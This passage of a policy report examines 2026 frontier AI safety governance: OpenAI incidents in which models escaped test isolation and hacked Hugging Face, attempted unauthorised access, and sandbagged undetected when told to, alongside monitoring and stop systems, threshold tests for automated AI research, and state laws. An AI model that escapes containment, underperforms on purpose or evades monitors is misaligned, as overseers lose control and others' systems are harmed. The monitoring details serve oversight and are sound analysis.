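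OpenAI paused access and wrote new tests based on what had gone wrong. It trained the model to retain its instructions during long tasks and added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions, because each step can look acceptable even when the sequence leads to an outcome nobody would approve. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions. OpenAI judged the missed actions to be minor, including a failed attempt by the model to get into other employees' machines. OpenAI then restored limited access, and several weeks later it had seen no serious attempt to get around the safeguards.

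OpenAI started with few users, close monitoring and a way to stop, which is roughly what METR and Apollo had asked for in 2025. But tests before staff use had not revealed the problem, which shows the limits of such testing. OpenAI's account mentions neither the Preparedness Framework nor any capability threshold, so the pause appears to have been voluntary.

### The Hugging Face incident

The breach of Hugging Face in July was far more serious. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, its models were taking internal cybersecurity tests with reduced safeguards so the company could measure their full abilities. They got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into Hugging Face, which nobody had told them to target.

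*OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Inside OpenAI, they were able to read 956 stored secrets. They also got into the systems of other companies' customers. GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, was involved, but the activity came mainly from a research model that OpenAI had no plans to release.

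About a month before a security alert on 27 June, an internal OpenAI team saw agents using the internet without permission. On-call staff investigated the alert and decided not to stop the test. OpenAI later conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". It also found that training had sometimes rewarded models for succeeding by unintended means, which can reinforce that behavior.

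When METR argued in January 2025 that models could be dangerous before release, it had no example of an unreleased model that had caused serious harm, but now there was one. Sabin notes that in the weeks that followed, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had also hacked real systems during pre-release testing. Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena, and other state attorneys general asked the company to preserve documents.

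OpenAI later tested the safeguards its public products had at the time and concluded that they would have prevented the incident. If so, customers were using models with stronger safeguards than OpenAI's own testers were. Some of this difference is hard to avoid in such tests, but a test without safeguards depends almost entirely on isolation, which failed in this case.

The framework's main rule on misaligned models might not have applied, because it covered large-scale internal deployment and a test is arguably not a deployment. The High security controls did apply during development, but they were worded too generally for an outsider to tell whether OpenAI had met them.

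### Astra reaches the Critical level

On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, a forthcoming model that had not been involved in the Hugging Face breach. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches this level if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets given only a broad goal.

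OpenAI paused all internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, which included isolated test environments, limits on network access and better protection of the model's weights. It also began to monitor every use of Astra as an agent, including in training and testing.

OpenAI's framework required safeguards during the development of any Critical model. Forlini's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes this as a commitment to pause development, while Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that development would slow until the right safeguards were in place. OpenAI did something in between, stopping the work that failed the new requirements and continuing the rest. This seems to fit the framework, which called for a halt only until the company had specified adequate safeguards. But such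 a halt can be very short, because OpenAI specifies the safeguards itself.

#### The training pauses

On 18 August, OpenAI revealed that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release (*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026). In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, and many Astra projects were waiting to move to more secure systems, with safety research due to move first.

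Forlini reports that OpenAI had never before paused parts of its AI development over safety. The company told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". That is a little hard to reconcile with its own announcement, in which it said that the Hugging Face incident and Astra's test results had made the work more urgent.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, reports that OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, after putting new security and safety requirements in place. OpenAI had also gathered enough evidence to rate Astra as Critical, the first of its models to reach that level. In expert tests, Astra had found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected web browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI nevertheless judged that its safeguards reduced the risk enough for release.

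OpenAI now said that protection against misaligned actions was necessary for a model at this level during internal development as well as after release. This requirement had no condition about long-range autonomy or large-scale use, the two terms that had made OpenAI's rule for High models hard to interpret in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex.

Part of the evidence was a test based on the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI gave models very hard hacking tasks and a tempting chance to attack the surrounding systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, took the chance in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. This is a large improvement on a failure OpenAI already knew about, but weaker evidence about new kinds of failure. OpenAI had written in July that no fixed set of tests could anticipate every behaviour. A model that recognised the test might also have behaved better than it would in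 ordinary use.

#### Hacking ability as the trigger

OpenAI's framework had a category for AI self-improvement, but it did not trigger these controls. The August announcements do not cite Astra's self-improvement results as a reason for the controls, though they do mention that "rapid progress in our internal research" added urgency.

A High rating in self-improvement required only tighter security, so a model that was excellent at research but mediocre at hacking could have been used throughout the company without the new monitoring. A Critical rating in either category would have brought a halt, but much could go wrong before a model reached that level in self-improvement.

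### What OpenAI monitors

OpenAI was already monitoring some internal use and training of its models before July, including staff use of its coding agent, Codex. OpenAI says it had focused on staff use of its most capable models and on those models' main reinforcement learning runs, which it considered the riskiest activities. It did not monitor all training, or every other case in which a model could use tools, for example to run code or search the web. The table shows how the coverage grew.

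| Period | Models and activities OpenAI monitored |
|---|---|
| Before the Hugging Face incident | Mainly staff use of the most capable models and their main training runs |
| From 7 August | All use of Astra as an agent, including training and tests |
| By 18 August | Also all reinforcement learning and tests that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol |
| By 18 November | Most internal and external use of frontier models, and all internal use involving tools |

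The August rule for training and tests depends on a model's general ability, not its hacking score. It therefore also covers a model that is strongest at AI research, which partly closes the gap in the framework.

The monitoring starts with simple detectors that examine the model's internal activity as it produces each small piece of text. Anything suspicious is passed to more powerful AI systems, which check the model's actions, its written reasoning and the whole course of the task for signs of unauthorised access, data theft, destruction and attempts to defeat the safeguards. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes. If a model has probably crossed an important security boundary, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

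OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing as the work being monitored, though this varies a lot between tasks. That is a substantial amount for a company short of chips, and it gives competitors that monitor less an advantage, but it is far from prohibitive.

A more difficult objection is that a model's written reasoning does not always reflect what it is doing. Forlini cites research at Anthropic and elsewhere that found this. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that OpenAI knew about the problem and had designed its training to reduce the chance that models would learn to hide their intentions. The detectors that look at internal activity and the record of actions give some further protection. The long-running model had openly described at least one of its workarounds, so reading its reasoning would have helped in that case, but a future model may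 not disclose them.

#### A test of the new rules

日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news article, reports that on 20 September an agent in training got through a gap in the network controls and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The monitors detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the work did not stop until two and a half hours later. OpenAI then suspended training and testing of its most capable models until 1 October while it investigated and added further barriers.

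OpenAI detected the incident much faster than in June, and this time it stopped the work. But two and a half hours far exceeded the 30-minute target it had set in August for highest-priority alerts. Either staff did not give this alert the highest priority, which would be odd for a model that had reached the internet from an isolated environment, or they missed the target.

In November, OpenAI introduced a central system called Control Room, which can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. It works on the computers that run the models, so it does not depend on researchers building a stop button into each experiment. This should remove delays in carrying out a decision to stop, but it does not speed up the decision itself.

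### From isolated research to staff use

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, gives the fullest description of the new controls. It divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model has to pass a safety review of both the model and its safeguards before it moves to the next stage. OpenAI says it may stop training or decide against a release if the evidence is not good enough.

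Every new model starts in the research stage, when staff can train, test and use it only in an isolated environment. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI relies on isolation and monitoring at this stage because it does not think alignment alone can yet prevent harm. It also says research can need stricter controls than a public product because the models have not finished their safety training, they carry out huge numbers of actions that no person reviews individually, and researchers may use them on a much larger scale. In one project, OpenAI had 10,000 agents work together on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluids.

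Internal deployment begins when employees use the model for ordinary work outside the isolated environment. The model may then have access to the internet, Slack, and OpenAI's source code and internal systems, which OpenAI calls a major change in risk. Before deployment, the company tests the model's alignment and how easy it is to monitor. Some tests look for particular failures, such as evading security restrictions. Others replay records of real internal coding work to see how the model behaves. OpenAI also adds the same filters against cyberattacks and biological weapons that it uses for the public, and generally requires employees using Codex to turn on an automatic reviewer that sends risky actions back to them. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) confirms that monitoring now covers all internal uses involving tools.

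Critics had long pointed out that internal deployment has no obvious starting date. OpenAI's starting point, when a model leaves its isolated environment, is better than a limit on the number of users because engineers can observe it. OpenAI also avoids having to decide in advance which uses are "high-risk", as Google DeepMind must, because every model must pass the review before staff use it for ordinary work.

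But a model could do a great deal of AI research in isolation. Thousands of agents could design and test improvements to the next model before OpenAI has completed the alignment tests for internal deployment. Isolation makes it harder for them to attack other systems, and monitoring may catch sabotage. Neither would slow the research if it began to advance faster than safety work, which is the danger that the self-improvement category was meant to address.

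The reviews are also internal. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group may examine the decisions at each stage, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. Any employee can propose that the company disclose an incident, but if people disagree about publishing it, the advisory group decides.

### The dispute over the preparedness team

OpenAI also reorganized its work on catastrophic risks while it was building these controls. The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which had assessed those risks, at the end of July, within weeks of the Hugging Face breach. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), which covers the report and OpenAI's reply, the work had gone to senior people in existing teams, with separate owners for biological and cyber risks, and nobody appeared to have lost a job. OpenAI described the change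 as streamlining before it sold shares to the public.

OpenAI denied the main claim in the Financial Times report. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson said, adding that the leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report.

Both sides agree that senior staff now lead the work by subject, and much of their disagreement is about whether this arrangement still counts as a team. It matters more whether anyone below the head of safety has the job of looking at all the risks together. Some of the framework's rules depend on combinations of abilities, such as hacking and long-range autonomy, and separate specialists could miss a danger that appears only when someone compares their results.

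### The missing framework

On 18 August, OpenAI promised to "evolve" the Preparedness Framework to bring together the safeguards for training and deployment. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* called this a rewrite. OpenAI does not appear to have published the new version by late November. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* still described the company as "working on a framework to codify these practices". OpenAI's *Safety* news page lists nine posts from 7 October to 9 November, none of which is a new framework. The November post on managing risk describes the company's practices but does not replace the Preparedness Framework. The Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI (2026) published in May to explain how it meets new legal requirements, does not replace it either.

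The September post suggests how far the rewrite could go. OpenAI argued that before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, developers should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a full safety case. This requirement would apply earlier than Google DeepMind's rule, which does not require a safety case for further training. But OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and presented its guidelines as a first attempt that it expected to change.

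Until OpenAI publishes its new framework, its most important controls on unreleased models are mainly practices it has described, which it could relax without amending the framework that California's law requires it to follow. In February, OpenAI also promised that a future version of the framework would clear up the ambiguity about long-range autonomy, but it has not yet published one.

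## 2026: testing whether models already automate AI research

A threshold for automated AI research takes effect only when someone decides that a model has reached it. OpenAI gives its models research tasks and compares the scores with an "indicative threshold" for High capability. Anthropic used to rely on similar tests, but Claude Opus 4.5 nearly saturated them in 2025. The company now asks whether its models could replace its researchers and whether the pace of AI progress has doubled. Google DeepMind combines warning tests with its own record of research progress.

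In November 2026, Anthropic said it had met its threshold, based on models it expected to build. Results published that autumn by OpenAI and Google DeepMind suggested that their models were still below their own thresholds. These findings are hard to compare because the same facts could meet one company's threshold but not another's.

### OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, published on 3 September 2026, describes five tests of AI self-improvement. OpenAI had introduced them with GPT-5.6 Sol because models were getting close to the top score on one of its older tests, and another turned out to include problems that could not be solved under the test conditions.

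The most realistic test uses 41 bugs that came from OpenAI's own research experiments and took experienced researchers hours to days to fix. Bugs waste computing power and delay results. Finding them mostly means searching through a lot of information, so OpenAI thinks debugging may improve earlier than other research skills. Some tasks also check whether a model given no hint about what to look for can rediscover misaligned behaviour that OpenAI had found in real experiments. Astra scored 78.05%, equivalent to 32 of the 41 bugs. That score was clearly better than GPT-5.6 Sol's, but OpenAI put it below its indicative threshold for High.

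In the second test, the model writes kernels for OpenAI's own hardware. Kernels are low-level programs that carry out core calculations on a chip. Each one has to give correct results and run faster than the existing kernel, and tricks such as fooling the timing program do not count. OpenAI reports that Astra did well.

The third test is about training. The model gets one H100, a powerful Nvidia chip, and a script that trains a small language model. It has to change the script so that the small model reaches a target quality sooner. The score is the share of the original training time that it saves:

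score = (original time − new time) ÷ original time, with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 1

If the original script takes 100 minutes and the new one takes 40, the score is 60%. The best human solution scores 72.38%, so it would take about 28 minutes, 3.6 times as fast as the original. Scores near the top are easy to misread because doubling that solution's speed would raise its score only to about 86%. Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI cautions that this result does not show an ability to design and run training on the scale of a leading model.

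The fourth test covers post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into a useful assistant. Astra has five hours and one H100 to improve a small open-source model on a given benchmark, choosing the data and methods itself. OpenAI compares the result with the raw model and with an already post-trained version. If the raw model scores 20 on the benchmark, the post-trained version 60 and Astra's version 50, Astra has closed 30 points of the 40-point gap and scores 75%. An AI judge gives a zero if Astra cheats, for example by training on the test questions.

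The last test is a set of 72 machine-learning competition problems, many from 2025 and 2026. OpenAI ranks each answer against a collection of strong solutions. OpenAI says this version is more informative than the 2024 original but closer to saturation, the point at which scores are too high to distinguish between models.

These are sensible tests of separate skills, but OpenAI defines High by a model's effect on the whole company, which must be equivalent to giving every researcher a mid-career engineer as an assistant. A model that fixes most bugs could still add little if researchers had to check all its work. Failing to fix the hardest fifth of bugs also wouldn't prevent a model from saving everyone hours a day. The scores are also not enough to determine whether the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, has reached High.

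### OpenAI's research intern

At about the same time, OpenAI announced that it had met a goal it had set the previous autumn, to build an automated research "intern" by September 2026. *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. OpenAI's next goal is to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

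The announcement's wording, taken alone, is consistent with a rating below High. An intern is less useful than a mid-career engineer, and the one described works on tasks people have already defined. The debugging score is also consistent with that rating, since most of those bugs were well-defined problems that took a skilled person hours or days.

OpenAI's usage figures make the fit more doubtful. Its research organisation logged 3.1 agent-workdays for every eight hours of human work. If an agent-workday were worth only a third of a mid-career engineer's day, the agents would already add about one such engineer per researcher, which is roughly the definition of High. The figure was also rising fast; in June, agents still did less total work than people.

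But an average can hide large differences between researchers. By mid-August, the median researcher who used coding agents was using more than $600 worth of computing a day, at the prices OpenAI charges customers. Researchers at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000 worth. A minority may therefore have had the equivalent of several assistants while many had much less than one, but OpenAI's definition refers to every researcher. Nobody has published what an agent-workday is worth. OpenAI's researchers ran a record number of experiments per person in August, but they also had more computing power by then, so the agents may not account for the whole increase.

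The two statements can therefore both be true, though probably only by a narrow margin. The answer makes little difference for Astra, because its Critical rating in cybersecurity had already brought stricter controls than a High rating in self-improvement requires.

### Anthropic's evidence

#### From more code to faster progress

Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in 2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because it counts lines of code without measuring their quality. According to The Decoder, company leaders estimated that Claude wrote more than 90% of all code, including scripts and experiments. In a March survey of 130 employees, the median estimate was that Claude Mythos Preview quadrupled their output. Anthropic thought the true figure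 was somewhat lower.

In July, METR (2026) estimated how much a researcher's total output rises when AI increases the amount of code they write. In one standard economic model, a researcher who used to spend half the time coding and now produces eight times as much code has a total output √8 = 2.83 times as high. Other models also gave more than 2. These results assume that the new code is as good, line for line, as code from before 2025. If half of it were padding, the real increase in code would be fourfold and the result would fall to √4 = 2. Anthropic's own doubts about the eightfold figure therefore cast some doubt on the conclusion, although the calculation also leaves out any help that AI gives with work other than coding.

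People's estimates of how much AI helps them depend heavily on what they are asked. In a survey on AI use that METR (2026) published in May, respondents said AI tools made them three times as fast, but that the value of their work had risen only by a factor of 1.4 to 2. The gap makes sense if AI encourages people to do quick tasks they would otherwise have skipped.

#### METR's estimate

The best evidence on the rate of progress comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it for eleven weeks. They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

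METR's main measure was an index that combines the results of many benchmarks into one score for each model. The scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure dropped to 1.4. One possible reason is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later gains. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Overall, METR judged that the pace of progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled, but it would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

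*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current speed-up, though other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025.

According to the commentator Mowshowitz (thezvi), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the estimate surprised METR's own staff, who had not expected substantial acceleration. (RSI is recursive self-improvement.) Their surprise is some reason to think the result did not just reflect METR's expectations. An earlier Anthropic system card had put the speed-up at about 1.7, and adding recent unreleased models raised it to about 1.9. From public models alone, one could argue that there had been a single jump with Mythos and no lasting change of pace.

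Two things seriously limit what outsiders can learn from the estimate. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so the published index is only part of the argument. The index also consists largely of tasks with clear answers, which research often lacks.

#### Replacing researchers

The first of Anthropic's two tests is whether its models could replace its whole research staff. In July, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 5 was "not close to substituting" for its scientists and engineers. On 1 September, it judged that Mythos 5.1 was still well below them.

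Two months later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which are the same model with different safeguards. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that, in testing, the model took 30 hours to turn the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form a computer can check. This is impressive sustained work, but it is weaker evidence that the model could decide which research is worth doing, because the goal was clear from the start and a computer could verify each step.

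Some forecasters expect that gap to close soon. Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated from Anthropic's data on automation and projected that Claude would lead internal research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. Extrapolations like this assume that the last and hardest parts of the job will be automated as quickly as the earlier ones.

#### Whether progress had doubled

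The second test is whether AI progress has doubled for reasons that probably involve automation. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic was less certain in the private version, as Brinsa (2026) describes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. Its central estimate was just under 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". METR is right, because the uncertainty was far larger than the distance to the threshold.

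In early November, Anthropic told potential investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's published assessment that Anthropic had already crossed it. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version.

On a strict reading, METR's central figures do not quite support that conclusion. Anthropic requires progress to be twice as fast as both the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much and the rate it would expect today without AI. METR's figure of 1.9 times the earlier rate comes close to meeting the first requirement but falls further short of the second. If the earlier rate is 1 and AI is responsible for 80% of the 0.9 increase, progress without AI would run at 1.18 (1.9 − 0.72), and current progress is about 1.6 times that. If AI's share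 of the increase stayed at 80%, progress would have to reach about 2.7 times the earlier rate to meet the second requirement.

This does not show that Anthropic was safely below the threshold. A rate of 2.7 is inside METR's confidence interval, and the 80% was a guess. AI was already helping with research during part of METR's comparison period, so the true rate without AI may have been lower and the ratios higher. The rule also counts a doubling that Anthropic only expects. That condition was much easier to meet, because progress was already close to double and there was no obvious bottleneck ahead.

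When Anthropic released the 5.2 models on 9 November, it nevertheless decided that they did not trigger the threshold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with Anthropic's decisions on biological weapons and misalignment but strongly objected to this one, because METR had published its estimate only days before. The next day, Anthropic said it had met the threshold on the basis of future models. The two statements are compatible if the first was about what the 5.2 models had already done and the second was about where the trend was heading, but the first alone would have misled readers.

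### Google DeepMind's findings

DeepMind has published much less about its own pace. Its October report on Gemini 4 Argon found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research.

How much this finding settles depends on what "end-to-end" means. If it refers to the speed of the whole research process, the finding directly addresses DeepMind's acceleration level. If it refers to research that AI carries out from start to finish, the finding mainly addresses the higher automation level, and models could still be close to the lower one.

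Outsiders can't tell whether DeepMind's research has sped up less than Anthropic's or whether DeepMind applies a different standard. DeepMind could clear this up by publishing an estimate like METR's, with a range. It probably already has much of the data.

### One developer under three definitions

A developer's AI could write most of its code and double each researcher's output compared with 2024, while overall AI progress is 1.5 times as fast as it was before AI helped. These figures are reasonably consistent. In Anthropic's simplified example, doubling the speed of algorithmic improvement without adding computing power also makes overall progress 1.5 times as fast.

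Under Anthropic's policy, the developer fails the replacement test because people still run the research. It also fails the observed-pace test because its rate of progress has risen by half, not doubled. It would pass only if it expected the rate to double soon.

The developer has probably reached OpenAI's High level, since doubling a researcher's output adds about as much as a capable full-time colleague would, which is close to OpenAI's description of that level. The developer is still far from Critical, because a model generation that took 20 weeks in 2024 would now take about 13, while OpenAI's lagging indicator for Critical is four weeks per generation, sustained for several months.

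The result under Google DeepMind's framework is unclear. The developer has used AI to speed up its research, but DeepMind no longer gives a figure for "substantially faster". Its old example was a doubling. A 50% speedup falls short of that, though many people would call it substantial. The framework's automation level would require AI to do the work of a whole research team.

| Threshold | Met? | What would follow |
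|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: models can replace all research staff | No | Nothing |
| Anthropic: AI progress doubles | Only if the developer expects it to double | Stricter rules on external review, and possibly a delay if competitors are well behind or all safer |
| OpenAI: High | Probably | High security controls |
| OpenAI: Critical | No | Nothing |
| Google DeepMind: acceleration | Unclear | RAND level 3 security recommended, and an approved safety case before high-risk internal use |
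| Google DeepMind: automation | No | Nothing |

Companies quote the share of code that AI writes more readily than any other figure, but it does not count by itself under any of the three policies. OpenAI's lower threshold, High, depends on what researchers get done, while Anthropic's second test and DeepMind's lower level depend on how fast AI improves. A company could therefore meet OpenAI's High threshold long before it met Anthropic's, so different results would not necessarily mean that either company had made a mistake.

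If progress rose from 1.5 to 2 times the normal rate, the developer would meet Anthropic's threshold and almost certainly DeepMind's acceleration level, but would remain well short of OpenAI's Critical threshold. Anthropic's threshold is therefore between OpenAI's two, and most of the difficult decisions of 2026 concerned that range.

### Weaknesses in the evidence

#### Tests that models outgrow

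OpenAI had to replace its research tests in 2026, as Anthropic effectively had to in late 2025. A new test helps for a while, but it prevents outsiders from following one measure from GPT-5 to GPT-6. Companies then rely more on judgement. Mowshowitz describes Anthropic's threshold decisions as ultimately "a function of vibes", but accepts that most of them turn out well.

A low score is evidence that a model lacks an ability only if the model was trying to do well. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform on tests deliberately, the model could do so without its monitors detecting it. OpenAI has not reported that Astra does this unprompted, and in its alignment tests Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. Still, a company that uses a low score to show that a model is below a threshold now needs separate evidence that the model did not underperform deliberately.

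#### Judgement by staff

Anthropic's March survey included 130 people, compared with 16 in its survey on Opus 4.6. A larger group reduces the effect of a few odd answers but does not correct an error that everyone shares, such as noticing the hours an agent saves and forgetting the time spent checking its work. Employees also know their own output much better than they know the pace of the whole company, which is what Anthropic's threshold concerns. In May, METR recommended that Anthropic add other kinds of evidence that would serve as earlier indicators. The index that METR used in the autumn has the advantage of not requiring people to guess how productive they are.

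#### No comparison without AI

The clearest way to measure AI's contribution would be a trial in which some people work with AI and others without it. METR (2026) reported in February that such trials had become unreliable because software developers now decline to do some tasks without AI. These are probably the tasks where AI helps most, so the trials would tend to underestimate its effect.

The problem is worse for a whole company. Anthropic cannot observe how fast it would have progressed without Claude, so it has to estimate this, and its threshold depends directly on the estimate. A company will attribute more of its progress to AI if it thinks it would have slowed down otherwise, and less if it thinks a new training method or a good year of hiring would have sped it up anyway. METR's figure of 80% is the best available estimate, though METR called it substantially uncertain.

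#### Signals that arrive late

A change in the rate of progress shows up only after a company has built and tested several models. METR found that Anthropic's models of 15 July had plausibly crossed the threshold, but only on 5 November, nearly four months later. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from those models was low. But in the meantime Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, and it released the 5.2 models four days after METR's finding.

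DeepMind's acceleration level has the same delay. Anthropic's rule partly avoids it by counting expected progress, but a forecast is easier to dispute than a measurement, and the company that makes the forecast is also affected by the result.

Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that it may make sense to add thresholds that come earlier or are easier to measure, with less demanding safeguards. OpenAI already publishes a measure that could be used for this, the ratio of agent work to human work, which rose from less than one to about three over the summer of 2026. A company can calculate it every week without estimating what would have happened without AI. The ratio does not measure progress, but a rule requiring a new review each time it doubled would have triggered at least one that summer.

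## 2026: laws that reach models used inside the developer

Before California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, AI developers had no legal duty to follow their own rules on staff use of their models. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill in September 2025, after vetoing a stricter one, SB 1047, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws. The three laws mostly require developers to publish their own rules, follow them and report some information to the state. None specifies which abilities are too dangerous for staff use or which safeguards a model needs.

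### What California requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so use by staff is not deployment. The law still covers staff use because its definition of catastrophic risk includes risks from a model's "development, storage, use, or deployment". The risk must be that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. That incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evading control.

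The main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations. Such a developer must publish a framework describing how it approaches ten subjects. Three of them bear directly on unreleased models:

- reviewing risk assessments and safeguards when it decides to release a model "or use it extensively internally"
- protecting unreleased weights from theft or tampering, including by insiders
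- assessing and managing catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight

The first is close to METR's 2025 demand for tests before widespread internal use. But Kwon and Casper point out that the law does not define "extensively". It also requires only a description of the developer's approach, so a brief review by the company's own staff might be enough. The list does not include automated AI research, so a developer whose models doubled the pace of AI progress would have to address that speedup only as a possible cause of one of the listed catastrophes.

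#### Reports to the state

Every three months, the developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. It can set another reasonable schedule if it informs the office. The summaries are confidential and exempt from the state's public records law. Late amendments to the bill exempted these assessments from public disclosure and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis.

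This gives a government regular but limited information about unreleased models for the first time. The office receives summaries without the underlying test data, and a developer that does few assessments has little to report. Six weeks of unannounced internal use, as with Claude Mythos Preview, can also fall entirely between two quarterly reports. Kwon and Casper add that the law does not specify which changes to an internal system require a new disclosure between reports.

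#### Incidents

A developer has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. There are four kinds:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this causes death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
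4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

This list is so narrow that OpenAI may not have had to report its July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, the most serious known incident involving an unreleased model. As far as is publicly known, nobody was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion, so only the fourth kind of incident could apply. The models did get past OpenAI's controls, and the test was meant to measure hacking ability, not to provoke an escape. But the breach was reportable as the fourth kind only if the models used deception against OpenAI and materially increased catastrophic risk, and the company could dispute both.

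### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *Illinois Governor signed Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315)*). Like California's law, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* define "deploy" to cover only making a model available to third parties.

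An earlier bill in the Illinois General Assembly defined deployment as using a model or making it available, which would have covered use by a developer's own staff. The definition particularly affects transparency reports, which all three laws require a developer to publish when it deploys a new model. These reports summarize the developer's risk assessments and their results. A developer that keeps a model for its own staff never has to publish one for that model.

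| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the duty to have a framework | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 |
| What the framework must describe | How the developer "approaches" internal-use risk | "In detail" how it "handles" that risk | How it "approaches" that risk |
| Summaries of internal-use assessments | Every three months, or on another schedule the developer sets | Every three months, or on another schedule the state accepts | Every three months, or on another schedule the state accepts |
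| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

New York's wording is the most demanding because a developer must describe "in detail" how it handles a risk, which makes it harder to offer only general principles. The state is also setting up an office within its Department of Financial Services that can write further rules, so the office could define "extensively" or ask for fuller reports. The law applies only to models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York.

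These differences could affect the whole country. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that OpenAI has endorsed the three nearly identical laws as the basis of a de facto national standard, an approach it calls "reverse federalism".

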